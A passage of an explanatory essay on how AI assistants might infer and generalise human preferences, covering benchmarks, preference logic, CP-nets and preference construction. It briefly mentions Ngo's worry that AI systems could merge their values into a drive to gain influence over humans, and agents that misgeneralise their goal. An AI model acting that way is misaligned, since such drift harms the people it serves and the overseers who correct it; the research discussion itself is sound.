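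He doesn't test the model. His evidence is that people can predict each other's values in situations neither has encountered, and that neuroscience explains much of motivation as calculations of expected value. This makes the model's structure plausible, but it doesn't show that a machine could recover someone's beliefs and basic values accurately enough to use the model.

The approach would work least well for tastes. If Mara simply enjoys the taste of chilli, all of its value is in r(o), and her other values don't help us predict it. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's remark that a man can explain why he exercises, but can't explain why he hates pain. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to avoid being stung. Inferring ends from means is also uncertain. Miriam may have got the shot because her employer required it. If a smoker wrongly believes that smoking is harmless,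 a learner that assumes she knows the risks will conclude that she cares little about her health.

### Separating values from surface features

Suppose Mara always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and by coincidence all of them are family doctors. If an assistant concludes that she likes family doctors, it may steer her away from specialists who would explain things just as well. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer the underlying preference or the coincidental one in cases like this.

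The researchers distinguish deep values, which people want to have on reflection, from shallow preferences, which people happen to have. The benchmark uses eleven deep values, including justice, honesty and respect for tradition, taken from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and a psychological theory of basic values. To find shallow preferences, the researchers had GPT-4o propose pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. They kept the 20 pairs that crowdworkers rated highest for being shallow, evenly balanced and widely applicable.

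In the examples a model sees, a deep value always comes with the same surface feature. The test question then swaps the features. One item concerns a user choosing AI assistants for legal work:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, reports often | Corrects past errors, reports rarely |
| Test (the model predicts the user's choice) | Avoids harm, reports rarely | Corrects past errors, reports often |

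A model that infers that the user cares about avoiding harm should predict the first option in the test, and one that infers that she likes frequent reports should predict the second. A model's score is the proportion of test questions on which it follows the value. The researchers combined values, features and settings in 400 ways, varied the number of examples up to 40, and asked each of nine models 12,000 questions. They also tried two other prompts on a smaller sample, one requesting a short rationale before the answer and the other with an instruction to follow the user's underlying values rather than her shallow preferences.

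| Model | Plain question | Told to follow values | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
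| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models did so slightly more often than smaller ones overall, although the larger model scored higher in two of the five comparisons within a family. Among the values, models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42 per cent, and they followed honesty and self-improvement least often.

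The number of examples made almost no difference. We should expect this, because the value and the feature point to the same option in every example, so forty examples can't separate them any better than four.

The score of 0.30 is how often the models followed the value rather than the surface feature. It isn't the proportion of correct answers, because the examples support both explanations equally. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the models tended to favour the surface feature even though the examples didn't. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always reasonable, since values don't always guide people's choices. They also didn't give the main test to people, so we don't know whether people would score higher.

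In a separate check, the researchers named the value a user cared about and asked which option she would choose. People picked the option with that value 91 per cent of the time and models 95 per cent, so the models could recognise a value once it was named. Instructing them to follow underlying values, without naming the value, raised the average only to 0.33. This supports the researchers' suggestion that models have difficulty inferring which value lies behind a series of choices.

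The surface features may also have been easier to spot than the values, because the instructions for writing the options banned naming the values but not the features. Part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.5 could therefore come from the wording. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) raises a similar problem with tests of whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture, where the score does not separate which cue a model prefers from how well it detects each one.

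The benchmark defines "Mara likes spicy food" as a shallow preference, like the example the crowdworkers read, which was liking blue Skittles better than red ones. A low score therefore means that when a taste and a principle fit someone's choices equally well, the model tends to infer the taste. It doesn't mean that the model is bad at learning tastes. Inferring the taste is often right when an assistant is choosing dinner, but it would be a serious fault when the assistant is choosing a doctor.

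The researchers describe the perfect correlation as a worst case, because real values and surface features don't always go together. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results for later ones. The scores show how that generation of models behaved, and the small differences between larger and smaller models are a weak basis for predicting the performance of much more capable ones.

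### The same difficulty in models of choice

Choice models with attributes, such as the Bradley–Terry reward models used to train chatbots, have the same problem. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat each comparison like a medical trial, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. They ask what must be true for past choices to predict choices between answers nobody has compared.

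One condition is that a limited set of features captures everything that affects how much a person likes a text. Another is that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. Mara's six dinners don't meet this condition because she ate no spicy dinner alone and no mild one with friends.

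A further condition is that nothing about the person affects both what she sees and what she prefers. Suppose doctors ask a chatbot specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn to score jargon highly for everyone else too. Similarly, if a language model concludes from the doctors' conversations that "users like technical detail", that written statement will be wrong for the same people as the reward model's scores.

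Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that the effect of a feature can depend on the task. The best length for a summary is shorter than for a story, so someone may like concise summaries but not concise stories. Similarly, Mara might like spicy food at dinner but not at breakfast.

Researchers often measure accuracy by predicting choices they held back from training, but this may not test whether preferences carry over to new situations. *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses a Bradley–Terry model to rank thousands of values, such as "copyright respect", by how language models trade them off. The rankings predicted 62 to 88 per cent of held-back comparisons, depending on the model, but those comparisons came from the same dataset as the training ones. The paper includes only a small check on a different kind of test. The accuracy gains from naming the dimensions of films have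 the same limit, because they were measured by predicting one film choice from nineteen others.

When the evidence fits several preferences equally well, which one is learned depends on the learner. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. A network could do this by looking for red things, for crosses, or only for red crosses. The researchers then placed two objects in each maze, covering every pairing of 24 objects, and recorded which one the network reached first.

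The networks' choices were surprisingly orderly. A single score for each object correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in 90 per cent of held-back pairs. The choices generally depended more on shape than on colour, although the training favoured neither. Some networks were then trained on a different goal, and they often kept what they had learned in the first round. If the two goals shared a feature, the networks' preference for that feature grew stronger and they learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change their final preferences.

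This resembles blocking, in which many mild dinners with friends would stop Mara from crediting the spice in later ones. But these were simple networks in simple mazes, and networks that process images are known to attend to shape, so the result is weak evidence about people. It does show that two learners can each generalise consistently from the same evidence but in different ways.

### When features come apart

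Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the proof about irrational agents, has studied what a learner should do once it notices such a tie. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI that learns to tell happy faces from sad ones. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every sad face has the word "sad". The AI is later shown smiling faces labelled "sad". Its goal could refer to either the expression or the word, because its training data fits both.

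Armstrong calls this model splintering, and he uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to the new situation. In his approach, the system detects that features that used to occur together no longer do, and generates several possible interpretations of its goal. Ordinary training doesn't do this. For example, agents learned to play a video game where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran to the right.

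There can be too many candidates to consider. Suppose a program learns to classify pictures that show either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also serve as a feature. New pictures without labels help to narrow this down. If some show a zero above a one, the program can detect that it has to choose between the top and bottom digits. Similarly, Mara's calendar in the new city could show an assistant that she now eats hot food without company. The assistant would then need to find out how much she enjoys those dinners, which the calendar wouldn't show.

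Other researchers have tested related ideas on images. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that when two features always occur together, standard training uses only the simpler one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), a system first learns several rules that all fit the data, then uses a small amount of new data to choose between them. For Mara, the system would keep both "likes spicy food" and "likes company" until a dinner had one without the other.

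If the system has to act before then, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose an assistant is planning ten evenings for Mara, each of which can be a hot dinner alone or a mild dinner with new acquaintances. One candidate values an evening plan by its h hot dinners, and the other by its 10 − h dinners in company. If we just add the two values, the total is always 10, so every plan looks equally good. If we add logarithms, the best plan maximises

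log h + log(10 − h)

This gives five dinners of each kind. A plan with only one kind does infinitely badly, because one of the candidates gets nothing. The mixed plan also produces evidence about which candidate is right.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that some candidates have nothing in common to combine. For example, a person's past behaviour might fit both always wanting a high bank balance and wanting a low one after a certain date. Armstrong replied that we should ignore reversals like this unless the person's preferences or behaviour hint at one. He also described conservative combination as a placeholder rather than a complete method, and said that how well concept extrapolation works is mostly a question for experiments.

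Some concepts extend to new situations in only one sensible way, while others split into several meanings. Armstrong's example is temperature, which once covered both how hot something feels and what a thermometer measures, and now has a separate meaning in physics. "Spicy" may also split if Mara tries horseradish for the first time. "She likes spicy food" could mean that she likes the burn of chillies or anything sharp, and her experience with curries doesn't show which.

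### Values that change as people think about them

A person's values can change as well as the situation. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone with many separate worries about harm to nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. She may then object to things her earlier worries didn't cover, and a learner that had correctly listed those worries wouldn't predict the new objections.

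Ngo thinks agents trade off simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values they already have. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, give a lot of weight to simplicity and accept conclusions that most people reject. Others keep more of their original values and put up with conflicts between them. He worries most that AI systems could start with acceptable values and combine them into a simpler value that people wouldn't want, such as gaining influence over humans.

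One commenter asked why an agent that values several things for their own sake would replace them with a simpler value, when it could use the simpler value as a shortcut and keep checking it against the originals. Ngo replied that specific values often give no clear answer when they conflict, but a simpler value does, though it may change the originals considerably. Another commenter suggested that people could instead resolve conflicts by adding exceptions to their rules, much as chess experts do.

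With tastes, people seem more likely to make exceptions than to simplify, and Ngo says they rarely feel the urge to systematise their taste in food. Mara can like chilli in curry and hate it in chocolate without feeling the need for a principle to reconcile the two. Ngo accepts that the whole account is very speculative.

He also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Someone who starts out caring about friendship in general may come to care mainly about particular friends. If this has happened to Mara, "she likes eating with friends" was accurate in her old city, but it meant eating with four or five particular people, and dinner with new colleagues won't appeal to her as much.

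### When to expect transfer

A general preference statement is more likely to hold in new situations if the evidence for it came from varied ones, especially if the possible causes varied separately. A few well-chosen observations can be enough. Across Mara's six dinners, "she eats more with friends" and "she eats more when the food is properly hot" fit equally well, with squared errors of 1.3 each. Suppose she then eats 4 tenths of a hot dish alone and 8 tenths of a mild dish with friends. After refitting both statements to all eight dinners, the squared error is 1.5 for company and 25.5 for heat. Two dinners are still little evidence, and one of the dishes might have been badly cooked, but they are more useful for choosing between the statements than a hundred more dinners like the first six.

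The attributes also have to keep their meaning. If Mara's observer would have rated a dish 8 but a restaurant in the new city calls it "medium", a correct statement about her tastes will lead to the wrong order. The same can happen when a word like "spicy" or "friends" covers things in the new city it didn't cover in the old one.

These conditions apply to all four views, but each view offers different ways to meet them. A learner that uses only choices needs attribute weights to predict anything about a new dish. Its predictions may be wrong if it learned the weights from attributes that always occurred together.

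A learner that treats all behaviour as choice has an advantage when the options change but the person's wants don't. If it has correctly inferred that Mara thinks hot food is worth twenty extra minutes of walking, it can plan her route through a city she has never seen, where a record of her old routes would be useless. This works only if the learner has separated what she wants from how she plans, which her behaviour alone can't guarantee.

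On Sotala's account of concepts formed from good and bad experiences, whether Mara's preference for spicy food carries over depends on whether she has come to value it for its own sake. The account doesn't provide a way to find this out before she moves.

Written statements can record a reason or a doubt. For example, an assistant could store "Mara likes hot food, perhaps because she eats it with friends" and use this to choose which dinner to suggest next. A language model can also use what it knows about other people to guess how far a preference extends. The benchmark results suggest that such guesses need checking, because the models favoured one of two explanations even when the user's choices supported both equally.

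## What follows from a general preference statement

Before an assistant can use "Mara likes spicy food", it has to work out what the sentence implies. A vindaloo is certainly spicy, but we can infer from this alone that Mara would like it only if she likes all spicy food, and people who say "I like spicy food" rarely mean that.

### A claim that allows exceptions

Linguists call sentences such as "ravens are black" generics. A generic generalises without indicating how many cases it covers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* shows that we can't translate it with "all", "most" or "usually". "Ravens are black" is true despite a few albinos, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one in a hundred does, but reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are.

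"Mara likes spicy food" can therefore be true even if she dislikes several spicy dishes, and it doesn't tell us what share of them she enjoys. A system's confidence in the statement can differ from the chance that she'll enjoy a particular spicy dish. Suppose a system is 90 per cent sure that Mara likes spicy food, and that she would enjoy 70 per cent of spicy dishes if the statement is true and 30 per cent if it is false. The chance that she'll enjoy the next one is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent.

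The linguist Manfred Krifka proposed in 1987 that a generic works as a default rule, which we apply until we learn something that overrides it. On this account, the assistant may presume that Mara will like the vindaloo until it learns that the kitchen has burnt it. But defaults can conflict. If Mara likes spicy food and dislikes aubergine, both rules apply to a spicy aubergine curry, and neither determines which takes precedence.

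It can also be unclear what a generic generalises about. On the usual analysis, one part of the sentence picks out the cases and the other part describes them. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" could mean that typhoons generally start there, or that this part of the ocean regularly produces typhoons. "Mara eats spicy food with friends" is ambiguous in the same way:

- When Mara eats spicy food, she is generally with friends.
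- When Mara is with friends, she generally eats spicy food.

The first could be true of someone who orders mild food at most dinners with friends, and the second of someone who often eats hot curries alone. An assistant choosing a restaurant for a group needs to know whether the second is true.

### Everything else being equal

We can also read "Mara likes spicy food" as a comparison. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a man tells his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He means that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, one that holds when everything else is equal. On this reading, Mara prefers a spicy dish to a mild one that is the same in every other respect.

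Unlike a generic, this statement allows no exceptions, but it covers far fewer cases. It doesn't rank a hot curry against a mild lasagne, because they differ in much more than heat. Suppose dinners vary in ten features, each either present or absent. That gives 1,024 possible dinners and 523,776 pairs. "Spicy rather than mild, everything else being equal" ranks 512 of those pairs. If Mara gives a statement like this for every feature, we can deduce the order of 58,025 pairs, or about 11 per cent. In the remaining pairs, each dinner is better than the other in some respect.

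Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of such deductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes the five principles of von Wright's system, which he published in 1963. Two of them are familiar: nobody prefers p to q and also q to p, and preferences carry along a chain. A third, amplification, expresses "everything else being equal". If Mara prefers p to q, then for any unrelated circumstance r,

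she prefers p with r to q with r, and p without r to q without r.

Suppose Mara prefers eating with friends to eating alone, and spicy food to mild. By amplification, we get four comparisons:

- spicy with friends over spicy alone
- mild with friends over mild alone
- spicy with friends over mild with friends
- spicy alone over mild alone

If we chain these preferences together, spicy food with friends ranks first and mild food alone ranks last, but we can't deduce whether Mara prefers mild food with friends or spicy food alone. So if her friends choose a restaurant that serves only mild food, the assistant can't tell from her two likes whether she would rather join them or go to the curry house by herself.

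A further statement, "Mara prefers company to spiciness", would settle it. By another of von Wright's principles, this means that she prefers company without spiciness to spiciness without company. He explained this in terms of changes. If Mara has both, she would rather lose the spiciness than the company, and if she has neither, she would rather gain the company than the spiciness.

### When one liking depends on another

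Many likes are conditional. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to represent them. For each attribute, a person names the other attributes that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the attribute's possible values for each combination of values the others can take, all else being equal. The result is a conditional preference network, or CP-net.

Suppose Mara always prefers company, but prefers spicy food when she is with friends and mild food when she is alone. Now the order is complete:

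spicy with friends > mild with friends > mild alone > spicy alone

The first and last steps come from her preferences about food. The middle step, where the food is mild in both options, comes from her preference for company.

Boutilier and colleagues show the same pattern with a dinner of soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. They found it somewhat surprising that these statements are enough to rank all four possible meals. They also point out that the statements imply the wrong soup is worse than the wrong wine, because the choice of wine depends on the soup. Similarly, losing her friends' company is worse for Mara than getting the wrong food, though she never compared the two directly.

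With more attributes, the statements may leave some pairs of dinners unranked. When the researchers add a main course that affects which soup is preferred, there are eight possible dinners and 28 pairs. The statements rank every pair except one. Both dinners in that pair start with vegetable soup, but one has the better main course with the wrong wine, and the other has the worse main course with the right wine.

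A CP-net makes it easy to find the best dinner when circumstances fix some of the attributes. The assistant first chooses the attributes that don't depend on others, then the ones that do. If Mara has to eat alone tonight, the assistant will choose mild food.

But people may not mean their statements as literally as this method requires. Suppose Mara says that she doesn't mind whether she has company, and that she prefers spicy food with friends and mild food alone. These statements sound reasonable, but they contradict each other if "doesn't mind" means that company makes no difference whatever she is eating. Spicy food with friends is then better than mild food with friends, which is as good as mild food alone. Mild food alone is in turn better than spicy food alone, which is as good as spicy food with friends, so spicy food with friends would have to be better than itself.

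Presumably Mara means that spicy food with friends and mild food alone are equally good. In such cases, Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two attributes as one, so she ranks the four combinations directly. A system that turns ordinary sentences into a CP-net would have to detect that her statements conflict and ask her what she meant.

Even a complete order doesn't show how much better one thing is than another. Suppose the assistant can book a mild restaurant, where Mara's friends will certainly join her, or a spicy one, where there is an even chance that they will. We could represent her order by giving the four dinners, from best to worst, utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0. The mild restaurant then has a utility of 9, and the spicy one has an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Utilities of 10, 2, 1 and 0 represent the same order, but they give the mild restaurant only 2, which makes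 the spicy one the better choice. Boutilier and colleagues deliberately leave risk out of their model. To include it, we would need to know how strongly Mara prefers one dinner to another.

A ranking also leaves out Mara's reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. She may eat with her friends because she enjoys their company, feels loyal to them, or fears being left out. Any of these reasons could produce the same ranking of the four dinners.

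### Cake, cookies and circular choices

Worley's remark about cake and cookies in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* raises a dilemma. General preferences can be inconsistent, while preferences tied to a context are little help in new situations. Worley gives no worked example of the inconsistency, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose Mara likes restaurants that are spicy, sociable and close to home. An assistant scores three restaurants from 1 to 3 on each attribute, where a higher score means spicier, more sociable or closer.

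| Restaurant | Spicy | Sociable | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry house | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Thai café | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Taqueria | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The assistant compares two restaurants at a time and picks the one that is better on more attributes. The curry house beats the Thai café on spiciness and closeness, the Thai café beats the taqueria on spiciness and sociability, and the taqueria beats the curry house on sociability and closeness. If the assistant changed Mara's booking whenever it found a better restaurant, it would keep changing it forever. The same kind of cycle appeared when three annotators ranked three answers differently and a developer combined their rankings.

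Mara's likes are consistent with each other. Read as ceteris paribus statements, they don't rank any of these pairs, because no two of the restaurants differ in only one respect. The cycle appears when the assistant ranks each pair by counting the respects in which each restaurant wins. Adding up the scores instead can't produce a cycle, but all three restaurants get 6 points. Counting spiciness double gives the curry house 9, the café 8 and the taqueria 7, while counting closeness double puts the taqueria first. The assistant needs weights to choose between the restaurants, and "she likes all three" doesn't include any.

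Tying preferences to contexts avoids such conflicts but requires far more evidence, because each circumstance that may or may not hold doubles the number of contexts. Ten such circumstances produce 1,024 contexts, and Mara's six dinners would leave at least 1,018 of them unobserved. A conditional statement such as "she likes spicy food when she is with friends" is a compromise between a general statement and a separate preference for every context, and it works well if company is the circumstance that matters.

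### Armstrong's partial preferences

Worley mentions Armstrong's research as an attempt to solve these problems and turn people's preferences into a utility function. Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences, which are judgements a person makes within her own mental model of a situation, comparing two possibilities that differ in only one respect. "I wish I was rich" is an example, and *simple and composite partial preferences* adds "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched".

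Armstrong's proposal has three main stages: collect a person's partial preferences, extend each one to situations she wasn't thinking about, and combine them into a single utility function. He wants a utility function because it is less likely to change when an AI system modifies itself and easier to transfer from one situation or agent to another.

Armstrong would collect partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. A long question can lead people towards an answer, and even a short one may create a new preference. Some questions also bring out several preferences at once. One of his examples comes from the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone deciding whether the firefighters should go in is probably weighing several things, so her answer isn't a single partial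 preference.

Armstrong proved that we can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, but this doesn't rule out finding these preferences, because they are part of how people think. He accepts that treating them as a person's real preferences is a normative assumption. One critic replied that we would also have to decide which mental models belong to the person. When Mara imagines what her friend would order, her mind may contain the judgement that mild is better, but that is her friend's taste, not hers. The critic also doubted that neuroscience would soon identify such models, and Armstrong admitted that reading them from the brain is mostly science fiction for now. He still thinks the definition is useful, because it can show when an easier method, such as asking people, is likely to fail.

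### Extending preferences to every possible world

In the second stage, each partial preference has to be extended to rank all possible worlds, but only by the criterion it concerns. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft wherever they occur. Some concepts are harder to extend. If someone prefers "natural" products, Armstrong would look at what she associates with the word, such as health, tradition and a lack of pollution, because these ideas are easier to apply in unfamiliar situations.

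Armstrong suggested that standard machine learning could do much of this. A commenter objected that he couldn't see how this was even close to possible. The commenter values positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He thought people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, a process nobody understands well enough to program. Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to an earlier part of his plan, which links people's concepts to things in the world, but agreed that machine learning could not yet do this.

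His partial answer is that concepts have clear central cases and unclear boundaries, so a preference should count for less the further a situation is from the central cases. In a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, he said that people have no partial preferences about situations they have never considered. He took this as a reason not to move too far from familiar conditions, since he thinks unfamiliar ones are more likely to lead to a very bad outcome than a very good one. This sensible advice limits the risk of extending a preference wrongly, but it doesn't show how to extend one correctly.

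### Combining preferences into one number

To combine partial preferences, Armstrong would give each one a weight based on how strongly the person holds it, put them on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences.

In *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, he worked out a simple version. Suppose a preference puts some possibilities in order from worst to best. Number them from 0 to n, and give possibility k the utility

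U(k) = 2k − n

If Mara prefers hot curry to medium and medium to mild, then hot, medium and mild get scores of 2, 0 and −2. Anything the preference doesn't rank gets 0. If her judgements form a cycle, the method treats everything in it as equally good, so the three restaurants would tie.

This produces numbers for how much better one thing is than another, but Mara gave only an order. The method assumes the steps are equal. If the menu divided the same range of heat into five levels instead of three, the hottest curry would get 4 instead of 2. Heat would then count for more relative to her other preferences, unless a later adjustment corrected this.

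A commenter found a more serious problem. People have preferences among good situations and among bad ones. Someone may want more social connection once everyone has food and shelter, and may prefer a country with a good safety net if she lives in extreme poverty. The method gives each group of situations an average utility of 0, so the bad situations come out as good, on average, as the good ones.

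The same thing happens if Mara likes hotter food with friends and blander food when she has a stomach bug. With three levels of heat in each case, the blandest meal when she is ill scores 2 and a medium curry with friends scores 0. A strong preference for being well could correct this, but only if someone has collected it. Armstrong later marked this version of the model as obsolete.

### Whether there is a right answer to find

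Charlie Steiner liked Armstrong's outline better than most proposals of its kind, but thought it relied too much on hand-designed parts. He noted that image recognition researchers had spent years designing features for computers to look for, but much larger models with almost no hand-designed features eventually did better. He compared Armstrong's plan to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also doubted that we could build a coherent set of values from many separate answers, because people would give each answer without keeping the others in mind.

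One reader replied that generalizing to new cases is a problem for all of machine learning, and that people learn the values of foreigners even though no two brains store concepts the same way. Steiner answered that people who agree about everyday cases can still reach very different conclusions about unfamiliar ones, and he expected an AI system whose concepts differed from ours to diverge from us in the same way.

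As in his reply to Worley, Steiner argued that preferences belong to our description of a person, not to her physical parts. Once we have chosen a model of her and a learning method, he argued, there is no further set of "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people lack *consistent* preferences, and that a system should look for a good approximation that takes account of the contradictions.

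This disagreement makes little difference to "Mara likes spicy food" in ordinary cases. If the assistant predicts that she'll enjoy a vindaloo, she can eat one and tell us whether she enjoyed it. We have no comparable test for a statement about a world that nobody has experienced.

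## Whether a system should act on inferred statements

Acting on Mara's behalf requires more than correctly predicting what she would do or feel, because the action also has to be acceptable to her. Even if the assistant is right that she would enjoy a vindaloo tonight, she may not want it to order one for her. She may be saving money, have promised to cook, or just want to pick her own dinner.

Even if Mara's enjoyment is all that matters, a prediction can justify suggesting a dish without justifying ordering it. Say there is a 66 per cent chance that she'll enjoy the vindaloo. A good dinner is worth 10 to her, a bad one −10, and making toast 0. Ordering without asking is worth 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 10 = 3.2 on average. If the assistant asks first, and Mara can judge the dish from the menu, she'll accept it if she'd like it and make toast if not, which is worth 0.66 × 10 = 6.6 on average. So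 the assistant should ask unless the interruption makes her worse off by more than 3.4. The case for asking would be stronger if it were choosing her a flat, because the stakes would be far higher and the interruption no worse.

### Choices or statements

The main reason to go by people's choices is respect. Mara doesn't have to explain to her assistant why she ordered the mild curry. If it brought her the hot one because "she likes spicy food", it would overrule her about her own dinner. Her choice may also reflect things the assistant doesn't know, such as a sore stomach.

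This argument supports respecting the choice Mara makes tonight. It gives much less support to a system that orders for her based on what she chose last month, because she hasn't chosen anything tonight. That system relies on an inference, as it would with any other evidence.

Other people can also strongly influence what someone chooses. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same to an observer whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. A company can count every extra hour that people spend scrolling as evidence that they wanted to scroll. A system that defers to choices like these is partly deferring to whoever designed the options.

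A general statement about what someone likes can discount some choices that don't reflect their preferences. Suppose Mara reorders the same curry every week because the app lists it first. A written profile can record that this is a habit and give more weight to the evenings when she read the whole menu. She can also read the profile and object that she orders hot curry only because it's cheap, which would be hard with a list of numerical weights.

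But a system that sets aside slips and habits has to decide which choices those are. If it treats tonight's mild curry as a slip because her profile says she likes heat, it is overruling her again. Her corrections aren't always reliable either, since people misjudge what has affected their enjoyment and sometimes approve of summaries that predict their choices no better. It seems safest to use the statement to decide what to offer Mara, and then give her what she chooses.

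### Preferences formed in answering

Both arguments assume that Mara already has preferences for a system to find. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in the early 1970s by showing that people's preferences can reverse when the question changes. Many people offered a bet with a likely small prize and a bet with an unlikely large one choose the first, but ask a higher price to sell the second. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Slovic's later work for the broader finding that preferences vary with whether people choose, rate or price the options. It also cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than the equivalent death rate.

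Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. If Mara chooses the hot curry over the mild one but would pay more for the mild one, there may be no fact about which one she really prefers.

*The Elasticity of Preferences*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, followed such changes over time. As in the research on choosing a police chief, people's preferences for attributes shifted to support the option they were coming to favour. When the participants repeated the task six to eight weeks later, their preferences had returned to near their original levels, and they shifted again to support whichever option was chosen the second time. The same thing happened when the researchers made one option look more favourable.

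This affects when an assistant should ask its questions. Suppose Mara usually rates the importance of heat at 5 out of 10, but her rating rises to 7 while she is ordering a hot curry and falls to 3 while she is ordering a mild one. If the assistant always asks as she orders, her answers will match her choices perfectly and seem to confirm them, even though the choices partly shaped the answers. Asking when she isn't ordering would give a better estimate of her usual preference.

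The return to earlier levels also suggests that people don't construct their preferences from scratch each time. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people construct preferences when something is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. A first-time parent buying a pushchair may not know whether a heavy or a light one is better, but a parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years does.

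In their first study, 84 students heard or read about unpleasant noises, which the researchers used because the students had no experience of choosing between them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted towards the students' pay. One group only read descriptions, and a second also heard the noises. A third chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly the worse option, and a fourth faced real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs.

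Preferences stabilised fastest in the group that faced trade-offs. In two further studies, choosing once and choosing repeatedly also increased stability. So a system has more reason to expect Mara to have a settled preference about curry, which she has chosen for years, than about whether a robot should cook for her guests. But stable preferences aren't necessarily accurate, because people can choose consistently based on a mistaken idea of what they enjoy.

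### Telling people what they like

If people partly form their preferences as they answer questions, a system that tells Mara what she likes may change what she likes. Kanwal and Tran describe elicitation as "itself an intervention in preference formation". They report that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were initially weak or uncertain. This is also when people are most likely to want an assistant's help.

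Suppose Mara orders spicy food half the time. The assistant tells her that she likes spicy food, and she starts ordering it seven times in ten. Her record now supports the statement better, partly because hearing the statement changed what she ordered. Predicting her orders more accurately therefore wouldn't show whether the assistant had discovered a preference or created one. To find out, researchers could show such statements to some people, withhold them from others, and compare what the two groups choose and enjoy.

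Not every change of this kind is harmful. A friend who remarks that Mara always seems happier after dinners in company may also change what she wants, and she may be grateful. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers aim for changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't result from manipulation. This aim is reasonable, but a system that can change what Mara wants might also change what she endorses.

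### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for general-purpose AI systems. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. That ranking can mean that someone tends to choose the option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. People construct preferences from reasons, which draw on "thick" concepts such as health, humour and helpfulness that both describe and evaluate. Like Sotala, they think a system needs to know these reasons to predict what someone would want in new situations.

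Values can also be impossible to weigh against each other. One of the paper's examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equal. If they were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one option should make the person prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

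Preferences also change. People learn and reflect, but they also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If Mara will want different things next year, it is unclear whether a system instructed to satisfy her preferences should act on her current ones or her future ones.

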